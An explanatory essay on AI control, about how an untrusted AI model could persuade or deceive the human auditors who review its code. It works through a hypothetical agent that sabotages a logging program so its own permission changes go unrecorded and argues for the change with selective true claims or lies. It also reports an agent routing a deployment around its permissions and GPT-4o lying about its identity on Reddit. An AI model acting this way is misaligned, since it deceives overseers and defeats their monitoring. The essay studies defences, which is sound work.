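# Limiting how an untrusted AI model can influence the people who audit it

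## The untrusted model, its auditors and the channel between them

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results that go into building the next models. People still decide which of that work to accept, largely by reading what the models wrote, so a model whose aims differ from the company's could persuade them to accept work they would otherwise reject. A small body of AI safety research studies ways to limit this risk.

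Suppose AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) write most of a company's code. Twelve employees decide which changes the company merges into its codebase, which systems it deploys and which odd events it investigates. An agent submits a change to the program that logs what the other agents do. In an attached note, it claims that the old program lost records under heavy load, that the new one does not, and that all the tests pass. The employee on duty has forty other changes waiting. She can work through two thousand changed lines, which would take the rest of the day, or she can read the note, rerun the tests and approve. Approving is sensible if the agent is doing what the company wants, but if it isn't, she may have let it rewrite the program whose records would have exposed it.

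### How much of the work AI already does

The twelve-person company is invented, but real developers have become much more like it. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at about three quarters of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

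The work left to people is mostly making decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's staff still set research priorities, judge which results are worth pursuing, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also monitors its models for signs of misalignment so that responders can step in before an incident grows.

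Code review has not kept up with code writing. Code output per Anthropic engineer tripled in the year before March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and the company's customers reported that many changes were skimmed when they needed a close read. By June Anthropic was calling human code review "a new bottleneck" and explaining it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose review once took a tenth of the effort behind a change, and AI makes the other nine tenths eight times faster. The change now takes 0.1 + 0.9/8, or about 21%, of the old time, and review has grown from a tenth of the total to nearly half. Unless review also speeds up, the whole process cannot become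 more than ten times faster, however fast the writing gets.

The twelve employees would feel this badly. At ten minutes a change, for eight hours without a break, they could read 576 changes a day between them. That is 23% of what Anthropic merged daily in May 2026 and under 2% of what it merged daily in September. (Anthropic has far more than twelve people reading code; the sum is only there for scale.)

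So developers ration human attention. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that wants most code changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author of the change. Claude agents check each change for bugs and security flaws. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two, though some parts of the code always need a person. Between June and September the team more than doubled its merged changes, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is decent evidence that the arrangement catches ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a model working against its developer, because a team undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem.

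### Untrusted models, trusted models, auditors and channels

The agent in the example is an untrusted model, which is a capable AI model whose developer cannot rule out that it pursues its own goals against the developer's wishes. Such a model may well be harmless. A trusted model is one that the developer judges not to be a serious danger in itself, either because it is too weak or because the developer understands it well enough. It is usually less capable than the untrusted model, so it can miss things even if it is safe.

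An auditor is a person who reviews the untrusted model's work and decides whether to accept it. All twelve employees are auditors, whatever their job titles. The channel is everything the untrusted model produces that reaches an auditor, including comments, explanations, replies to questions and the work itself. Even if a developer deleted every explanatory note, the auditor would still be reading function names, test descriptions and charts that the untrusted model chose.

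Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair means or foul. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which misrepresents information or exploits biases in ways likely to damage the quality of a person's decision. They treat deception as the special case of manipulation that plants a false belief. The change to the logging program could come with any of these:

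- Rational persuasion: the agent attaches a test that makes the old program lose records, and the auditor can run it for herself.
- Manipulation without a false word in it: the agent mentions that the release goes out in an hour and that two senior colleagues approved its last six changes. Both statements are true, and neither has any bearing on whether this change is safe.
- Deception: the agent writes that the program still logs every kind of action it logged before, when the new version leaves one out.

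El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since most real attempts to convince someone mix the two. They add that rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact. Their example is a person who, for good reasons, gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Such cases are common in code review. For example, forty passing tests are a good reason to think well of a change, but the auditor may not know that none of them covers the part that matters. An untrusted model could therefore steer an auditor with only true and relevant statements, by choosing which ones to make, and a safeguard that removed only lies and pressure would not prevent this.

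### What AI control aims at

AI control is the branch of AI safety research on how to get useful work safely out of a capable model even if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developer's. While alignment researchers try to give a model the right goals, control researchers leave open what its goals are. They plan as if the model will do harm whenever it can get away with it, and look for precautions under which it mostly can't. The developer restricts what the untrusted model can touch, has a trusted model scan its output, and passes suspicious cases to auditors, who don't have time to read everything. The precautions also have to leave the model worth using, since a developer could otherwise make it safe by switching it off.

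Parts of this are already ordinary security practice. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes treating agents as "a new type of insider threat". Each agent gets the fewest permissions its job requires, and the company logs every action the agent takes. After one model upgrade, an agent without permission to deploy a fix asked another agent to deploy it, and a human review step stopped the attempt. Clinton concluded that developers should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on its instructions or on beliefs about its capabilities. The threats he addresses are mainly hijacked agents, poisoned software components and ordinary security bugs. Control research covers a further case, in which the model turns against its developer without an outsider's involvement.

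### Why the auditor is a weak point

A permission setting blocks a forbidden request no matter how good the argument for it is. Auditors are needed for decisions that require someone to weigh the arguments, and anyone who does this will sometimes accept a bad one. A developer cannot fix this by hiring stubborn people, because an auditor whom no explanation could persuade would reject good work along with bad, and the company would get nothing from its model.

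The auditor's decision also overrides other safeguards. Suppose a trusted model flags the change to the logging program. The flag achieves nothing if the auditor then asks the untrusted model about the change and dismisses the alarm after reading a fluent answer. Control schemes send people the hard and suspicious cases, so auditors make the decisions that are most open to argument.

The worry that a confined AI might talk its keepers into letting it out is older than language models, but it has become less hypothetical. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Incident Report*, which describes tests where an agent put social pressure on a real software maintainer to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused.

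Nobody has measured how often tired auditors at an AI developer would refuse approval, but a survey of software teams gives some idea of the conditions they work under. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on answers from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45% of them, and 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, while 58% said that they grasped the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. The survey's sponsor sells automated code review, so it had an interest in finding that human reviewers are overworked. Even allowing generously for that,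 a large share of approvals seem to rest on the reviewer's idea of what a change is for, and in AI-written code that idea may well come from the AI.

One possible response is to stop using human reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. On this view, having people inspect AI-written code is a dead end because the queue grows as agents write faster, until review becomes a formality performed under time pressure. This account of human review fits the survey well, but the proposed remedy depends on the reviewing agents sharing the developer's goals. If the reviewer is another copy of the untrusted model, the developer has the same doubt about its goals and loses the independent check. In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations already rely on agents to review the code those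 same agents wrote. If the reviewer is a trusted model instead, it is probably weaker than the model whose work it judges, and somebody has to decide what to do when the two disagree. Either way, a person ends up making that decision unless the developer is willing to accept a machine's verdict on deployments and investigations as well as on bug fixes.

### Why a small staff makes it worse

A model that can see who approved what has only twelve auditors to learn about, and their past comments and decisions are in the project's history. A larger staff isn't necessarily safer, because a model that can resubmit a rejected change has more auditors to try. Suppose each auditor independently has a 3% chance of accepting a particular harmful change. A model that gets one attempt succeeds 3% of the time. If it can submit the change to all twelve in turn, the chance that at least one accepts it is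 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%, and each additional auditor raises that chance.

Each auditor also has prolonged contact with the model. If the twelve share their 576 changes a day evenly, each reads 48, or about 12,000 in a working year, all from the same model or closely related ones. With 1,200 auditors, each would read about one every other day. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that prolonged contact is riskier than a single message because an AI system can adjust its approach to what the person has just said and, over many exchanges, shift their view in steps too small to notice. Long contact can matter even if the model doesn't remember the auditors. If the developer trains it on which changes won approval, training will favour whatever wording tends to win approval from these twelve people, even if nothing in the model amounts to a plan.

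The auditors also depend on the model's account of its own work. An engineer who knows a program well can tell when a summary of it is wrong, but that knowledge is getting scarce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Only 18% of Kerner's respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change might spread. An auditor without that context has little to check the summary against except further answers from the model that wrote it.

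Finally, there may be nobody to watch the auditors. People review very few of the conversations that AI systems have with users, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as a separate risk. In a company with twelve auditors, only the other eleven are qualified to notice that a colleague has become too easy to convince, and they have their own queues and read the same model's notes all day.

### The measures, in the order a message meets them

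Every measure against this kind of influence removes something from the channel or changes who is at the end of it, and makes an honest model's explanations worse along with a dishonest one's. Filtering removes parts of a message, so the note about the logging program might reach an auditor with the test results but without the remark about the release in an hour. In paraphrasing, something other than the untrusted model rewords the note before the auditor reads it. A trusted model can also act as an intermediary, reading the untrusted model's output and giving the auditor its own report. Rotation changes which auditor deals with a given model or line of work, on a schedule or at random, so that no one person reads this agent's notes all year. Blinding withholds information that could bias the auditor, such as her colleagues' verdicts on the same change, or withholds information about the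 auditor from the model. Red-teaming tests all of these measures. A person, or a model acting on instructions, tries to get bad work past the auditors, and the developer counts how often they let it through.

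## Find out what makes an AI's messages persuasive

Restricting the channel protects an auditor only if it removes whatever was persuading her. Suppose a developer worries that its agents are pressuring auditors, so it strips every mention of deadlines and senior colleagues from the agents' notes. This will help a great deal if such remarks are why auditors approve bad changes. But if the auditors are persuaded by thirty technical statements that all seem to favour approval, the filter won't help, and the developer may stop looking for the problem.

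Most of the evidence comes from experiments on political opinion, which is very different from code review. But the experiments are large and careful, and they fairly consistently suggest that AI models persuade mainly by making many factual claims, whether or not the claims are true.

### AI models against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments measured opinions. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in percentage points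 (pp) between its participants' final ratings and the control group's, adjusted for each person's first rating.

| Human persuaders | Background | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Online workers, representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | UK fundraising firm, typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top tenth or so of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
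| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters every advantage they could think of. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 pp, while the AI models moved them by 13.9 pp across the first two experiments. (The lead of 4.6 pp in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments and puts the AI effect at about 12.9 pp.) Even the most persuasive debater in those two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp. Most of the effect wore off over the following months for both AI and human persuaders.

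An auditor's approval is an action, however, and an AI that changes people's opinions may not change their behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group. A conversation with a canvasser, from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to at least one kind of action, though one that cost participants at most £1.

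### Holding the AI to human length and speed

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 54% more fact-checkable claims. They now moved listeners by 9.7 percentage points, which was not significantly more than before and still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

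Handicapping the AI worked much better. Without limits, it averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second. Under limits that matched the debaters' habits, it averaged about 55 words, took 92 seconds to reply, and made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. It became 4.2 percentage points less persuasive, which put it level with the coached debaters.

This is somewhat encouraging for people designing safeguards. The limits cut the AI's words by about four fifths and its claims by two thirds, but reduced its persuasive effect by only about 30%. The limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and a developer would not want someone that persuasive writing to its auditors all day in defense of bad code.

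The limits also changed length and speed together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave a listener less chance to think of objections. An auditor who reads notes from a queue already sets her own pace, so a word limit on notes might gain less than 4.2 percentage points.

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation, is the best candidate for what the limits took away. Consistent with this, listeners' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 percentage points under the limits, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, and it predicted persuasion better than word count did.

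The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so halving the number of claims reduces the effect by about the same number of percentage points whatever the starting number. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, which works out to about 2.6 percentage points per halving. On these figures, a developer would have to cut the number of claims drastically to bring the effect close to zero.

Thirteen groups is a small sample, and one detail doesn't fit the account well. The coaching figures imply that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, yet they did as well as the constrained AI did with twelve. Each claim from a good debater was apparently more persuasive than each of the AI's. A model limited to five claims might learn to choose them as well as the debaters did.

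It is also unclear why extra claims persuade. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The data fit all three explanations, but which one is right affects whether a developer should expect a cap on the number of claims to help. If people respond to the length of the list, showing an auditor only three of thirty claims should remove most of the effect. If a single well-chosen argument persuades them, a cap achieves little against a model that has already learned what this auditor cares about.

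### Facts do better than psychological tactics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI persuades by psychology instead, for example by telling moving stories or appealing to the listener's values. The study covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. It randomly assigned persuasion strategies to the models and measured people's opinions before and after, much as the later experiments did.

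A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them the most, by 10.6 points. The next best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences before arguing. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

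People's doubts about an AI's empathy may not be the only reason these techniques fail, because the techniques also seem to fail when humans use them. The human persuaders in the 2026 study said they had relied more on stories, values or questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

This makes it hard to filter the persuasion out of an agent's messages. Flattery, pressure and emotional appeals are the easiest parts of a note to recognise, and an auditor loses nothing if a filter removes them. But most of the persuasion seems to come from facts about the work, which are the reason she reads the note.

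Forbidding conversation looks somewhat more promising. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a single 200-word message. With GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, the message alone moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. If auditors respond like these participants, a developer could remove about a third of the effect by letting them read an agent's note but not talk to the agent. But this would also stop auditors from asking the questions that expose a bad change.

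The 2025 experiments show how a model can become more persuasive without anyone choosing a tactic for it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's view. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 7.3. The selected replies contained more claims, and a slightly larger share of those claims were false. A developer that trains its agents on which changes get approved is applying a version of this process to its own auditors.

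Model size also matters, but less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, differed by 3.5 percentage points because OpenAI trained them differently in the later stages. Today's models are much more capable than all of these, so the published effects may understate how much they could persuade an auditor.

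### Listeners rarely notice false claims

The more a model relied on factual claims, the less accurate those claims tended to be. Across the 2025 study, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than the earlier one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

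False claims seem to be a by-product of persuasive messages rather than what makes them persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large open-source model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A filter that deletes false statements would therefore reduce persuasion mainly by leaving fewer statements. It would still be worth having, because listeners don't catch false statements themselves.

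In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were linked to a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true claims were.

Auditors know their own field better than survey participants know housing or tax policy, and they can look things up, so they would presumably catch more false claims. How many more depends on how those claims are distributed. The most persuasive combination of methods in the 2025 study produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them false. An auditor who checked two of those at random would find a false one about half the time. But an untrusted model could make fewer false claims. If only one of its 22 claims is false, and that one concerns the kind of action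 that a new logging program fails to record, two random checks will find it one time in eleven.

### When there is a right answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) tests persuasion on questions that have a correct answer. In that respect it is closer to auditing than experiments on political opinions are, since the question of whether a code change loses records also has a correct answer. In the experiment, 888 people each answered ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, choosing between two possible answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for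 successful persuasion. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, they got 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, 55.1%. Human persuaders had smaller effects, moving accuracy to 78.0% and 62.4% respectively. Claude wrote only about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote 14.

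Given these figures, sensible auditors will keep listening to an agent they do not trust. If a share *q* of its arguments are for the wrong answer, a listener's expected accuracy is 82.4 − 27.3*q* per cent. That beats the 70.2% she would get alone unless *q* is above about 45%, so an AI could mislead people on two questions in every five and still leave them better off on average. But average accuracy is a poor target for a developer if accepting one act of sabotage does far more harm than rejecting several improvements. For that developer, accuracy on the bad changes matters most, and listening to the AI lowers it.

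Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, and a partly different set of questions. Overall, DeepSeek persuaded people about as often as the human persuaders in the earlier experiment did. But when it argued for wrong answers, it was still more persuasive than the humans, and it lowered people's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points.

The quiz takers did learn to be wary. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each later question. Nearly all the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. When quiz takers saw through such an argument and remained at least 80% confident in the right answer, their agreement with Claude on other questions dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%.

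Auditors can't rely on learning in this way. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so there were many wrong arguments to catch. A misaligned agent could do honest work for months before arguing for one bad change, and by then the auditor's experience would lead her to believe it.

Liu and colleagues have another explanation for why AI persuades. When they analysed five features of the persuaders' writing together, only Claude's heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally" reliably accounted for its lead; word count did not. If they are right, a developer could make a note less persuasive by toning down its wording instead of removing claims, so the note would keep all of its facts.

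Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2026 and did not find it. Their AI models used fewer such words than the human persuaders did, and were still more persuasive after adjusting for this difference. Claim density is better supported because it predicted persuasion in much larger samples and is consistent with an experiment that varied how much the AI could write. Still, a few lines about a trivia question may persuade people differently from 15 minutes of messages about public policy, and an agent's note on a code change could resemble either.

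### Whether laboratory effects appear in the world

If AI is this persuasive, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them in the American midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and found almost none. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and only 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted. Republican groups also paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did better than the polls predicted. The polling error is weak evidence, because it could have many causes and an advertisement is not a conversation, but the reply rate is harder to dismiss.

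A better-controlled field experiment supports the sceptics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

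The usual explanation is attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and says the hard part is getting someone's attention and then shifting an opinion they already hold. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments have volunteered for long, information-heavy conversations and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default. The experimenters largely agree, and both Hackenburg papers warn that the conditions that make AI most persuasive are difficult to reproduce outside a paid survey.

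Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the laboratory results. Linch places current models somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and movements. Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) keeps that estimate for the real world but places laboratory performance higher, between professionals and the best humans. One reason for the lower real-world estimate is that industries that depend on persuasion have not adopted AI any faster than other office-based industries.

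But in one of Linch's cases, a large effect did appear outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted text written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people share their opinions and invite others to change their minds. By Linch's account, the AI did better than about 98% of the forum's users, and it lied freely about who it was. People go to that forum to read arguments, so a large effect there is what one would expect if attention is the main obstacle.

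### Auditors are paid to read

Lack of attention is a good reason to expect little from a chatbot that texts voters, but it protects an auditor much less. Kalla discounts survey experiments because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. An agent that submits a change comes close to forcing one, because somebody has to decide whether to accept the change, and the attached note argues for acceptance. Kalla's result for the single open conversation therefore looks like the better guide of the two.

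Simon's other obstacle to persuasion, the opinions people already hold, is also missing. An auditor who opens a change submitted that morning has no opinion of it to defend, whereas a voter may have held an opinion on taxes for twenty years. Tadepalli is right that people in experiments trust the AI too readily, but an auditor has better grounds for trust than those people do, because most of what the agent told her last month was probably true.

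The attention argument still partly applies where auditors are overloaded. An auditor with forty changes waiting will not spend 14 minutes on a conversation, and may read only the first few lines of a long note. A large number of detailed claims would then persuade her less. This might not help her much, because she would be approving the change based on its summary, or because the note looked thorough.

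Kalla's result for quiet persuasion is more reassuring, since it suggests that a model gains little by dropping hints into conversations about other things, even over two months. But this may not hold when every conversation is about the model's own work, because the question of whether to accept that work comes up each time.

Auditors may also be easier to persuade because they know they are dealing with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them were talking to an AI that argued against their starting position, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had said that an AI's position seemed fixed, so there was little point in disputing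 it. This may apply less to engineers, who correct coding agents every day and know how readily the agents change their position.

Auditors have expertise, responsibility for the outcome and the means to check, all of which the people in these experiments lacked. An auditor can run the tests, whereas the rules of Liu and colleagues' quiz forbade searching the web. Being able to check is probably the most important difference, but it helps only when the auditor has time to do it. There is little evidence on expertise. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. However, these figures only compare the AI with other persuaders and don't measure how well knowledge protected anyone from persuasion.

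If effects of this size carried over to auditing, they would matter a great deal for borderline decisions. Suppose auditors' confidence that a particular bad change is safe follows a bell curve with an average of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that they approve anything above 70. Without persuasion, 16% of them approve the change. If the agent's messages raise everyone's confidence by 13.9 points, 38% do. If limiting the agent to human length and speed reduces that shift by 4.2 points, 30% do. These inputs are invented, but with similar ones, the limit would still undo less than half of the increase in approvals.

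### What no study has measured

No study has followed trained auditors as they judged one model's technical work over months. Hackenburg and colleagues measured single conversations about policy and charity. The quiz questions had right answers, but each person saw only ten and could not investigate them. Kalla's participants used their chatbot for eight weeks, but the study measured their opinions, and nobody's job depended on those. Over time, auditors could become harder to persuade as they learn which of an agent's claims tend to be wrong, or easier to persuade as a long run of good work gives them less reason to check.

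In all of these experiments, too, the persuader had to argue about something it had not made. An untrusted model writes both the tests and the note that cites them, so it can also control which statements about passing tests are true.

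## Decide which parts of a message auditors may see

If auditors are persuaded mostly by the facts in an agent's note, deleting flattery and deadlines is not enough to make the note safe. The developer also has to choose which facts an auditor gets from the agent, and in what form. This means choosing a level of access. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the work. Higher levels add the agent's verdict on the work, then evidence the auditor can check, then an explanation, and finally a conversation with the agent.

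### One code change at five levels

Suppose the change to the logging program contains one act of sabotage, which stops the program from recording when an agent changes its own permissions.

If the auditor sees only the work, she has two thousand changed lines to read and forms her own view, because nobody has told her what to conclude. But the reading takes the rest of her day, and she may not know what the change is for. The agent still has some influence, because it chose the function names, the code comments and the size of the change. One missing line is much harder to notice among two thousand than among fifty. A developer can strip out comments automatically and cap the size, but the auditor needs the names to understand the code.

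A verdict adds only a few words, such as "ready to merge, 97% confident", so it gives the agent very little room to argue. It would help the auditor decide which of her forty changes to read closely if the agent sometimes admitted doubt. But submitting a change already implies that it is ready, and a dishonest agent can write "97%" as easily as an honest one.

The third level adds evidence, which here means the tests with their results and the logs that the old and new programs produced from the same hour of activity. If the auditor can rerun the tests and both programs on a machine the agent can't access, she doesn't have to trust the results it reported, but she still relies on its choice of what to test. The two logs will reveal the sabotage only if some agent changed its permissions during that hour, and the untrusted model may have picked the hour.

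An explanation consists of the commit message (the short description stored with a code change) and a longer rationale. Suppose the agent writes in the rationale that the old program lost records when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) wrote to the log at once, and that the new program puts the records in a queue. The auditor then knows what the change is for and where to look, so the review might take twenty minutes instead of a day. But the agent has chosen where she looks. If she spends the twenty minutes on the queue, which works correctly, she won't examine the list of recorded actions.

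In a conversation, the auditor can ask whether the new version records everything the old one did. This is the right question, and no lower level guarantees an answer to it. But asking it shows the agent what she suspects. The agent can lie, or it can truthfully answer a slightly different question, for instance by saying that the new version stores 8% more records than the old one.

### When explanations help people catch errors

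Experiments on AI advice mostly compare an answer alone with an answer plus an explanation. They test for over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Explanations from earlier AI systems listed the features that had influenced a prediction. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that such lists often did not improve people's decisions beyond the prediction alone.

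Explanations in fluent prose may not do better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 judgements each about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style made people more accurate. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came when the AI was wrong.

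Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people picture puzzles with a missing panel and recorded each person's choice three times. Accuracy rose from 37.0% before any help to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Average confidence hardly changed after the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without making people more accurate.

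A second experiment, with 100 people, suggested the same thing. The AI was right on six out of ten puzzles. People who saw explanations written by an AI model corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw the probability it gave each option corrected 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, this difference was just short of statistical significance.

But explanations worked well when Cohen and colleagues switched to logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty people answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

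| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. People who saw them were the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

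Explanations may have helped here and not with the puzzles because a logic question is a short text, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the question itself. It is harder to match a description in words to a grid of shapes. If this is right, explanations should help an auditor much more with a fifty-line change than with a two-thousand-line one. However, Cohen and colleagues changed the model as well as the task, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the puzzles and the newer ChatGPT-5 to explain the logic questions, so the better results may simply come from better explanations.

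A bigger problem is that the AI in these experiments was wrong by mistake, whereas an untrusted model may be wrong on purpose. An honest explanation of a wrong answer often contains the faulty step, which a careful reader can find, but an agent that knows its change is bad can leave that step out. Marusich and colleagues note that they tested only good-faith explanations, and they cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. The LSAT result is therefore a good reason to show auditors the explanations of a model that makes honest errors, but a weak one if the model might be sabotaging its work.

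### Put the evidence in front of the auditor

People use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The AI called each claim true or false and was wrong about half of them. People had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's answer or ask for more research, and they could open two source documents in the same window.

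About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10–28% of people clicked the links. Auditors presumably behave similarly, so test results on the review page should get far more attention than a link to a folder of results.

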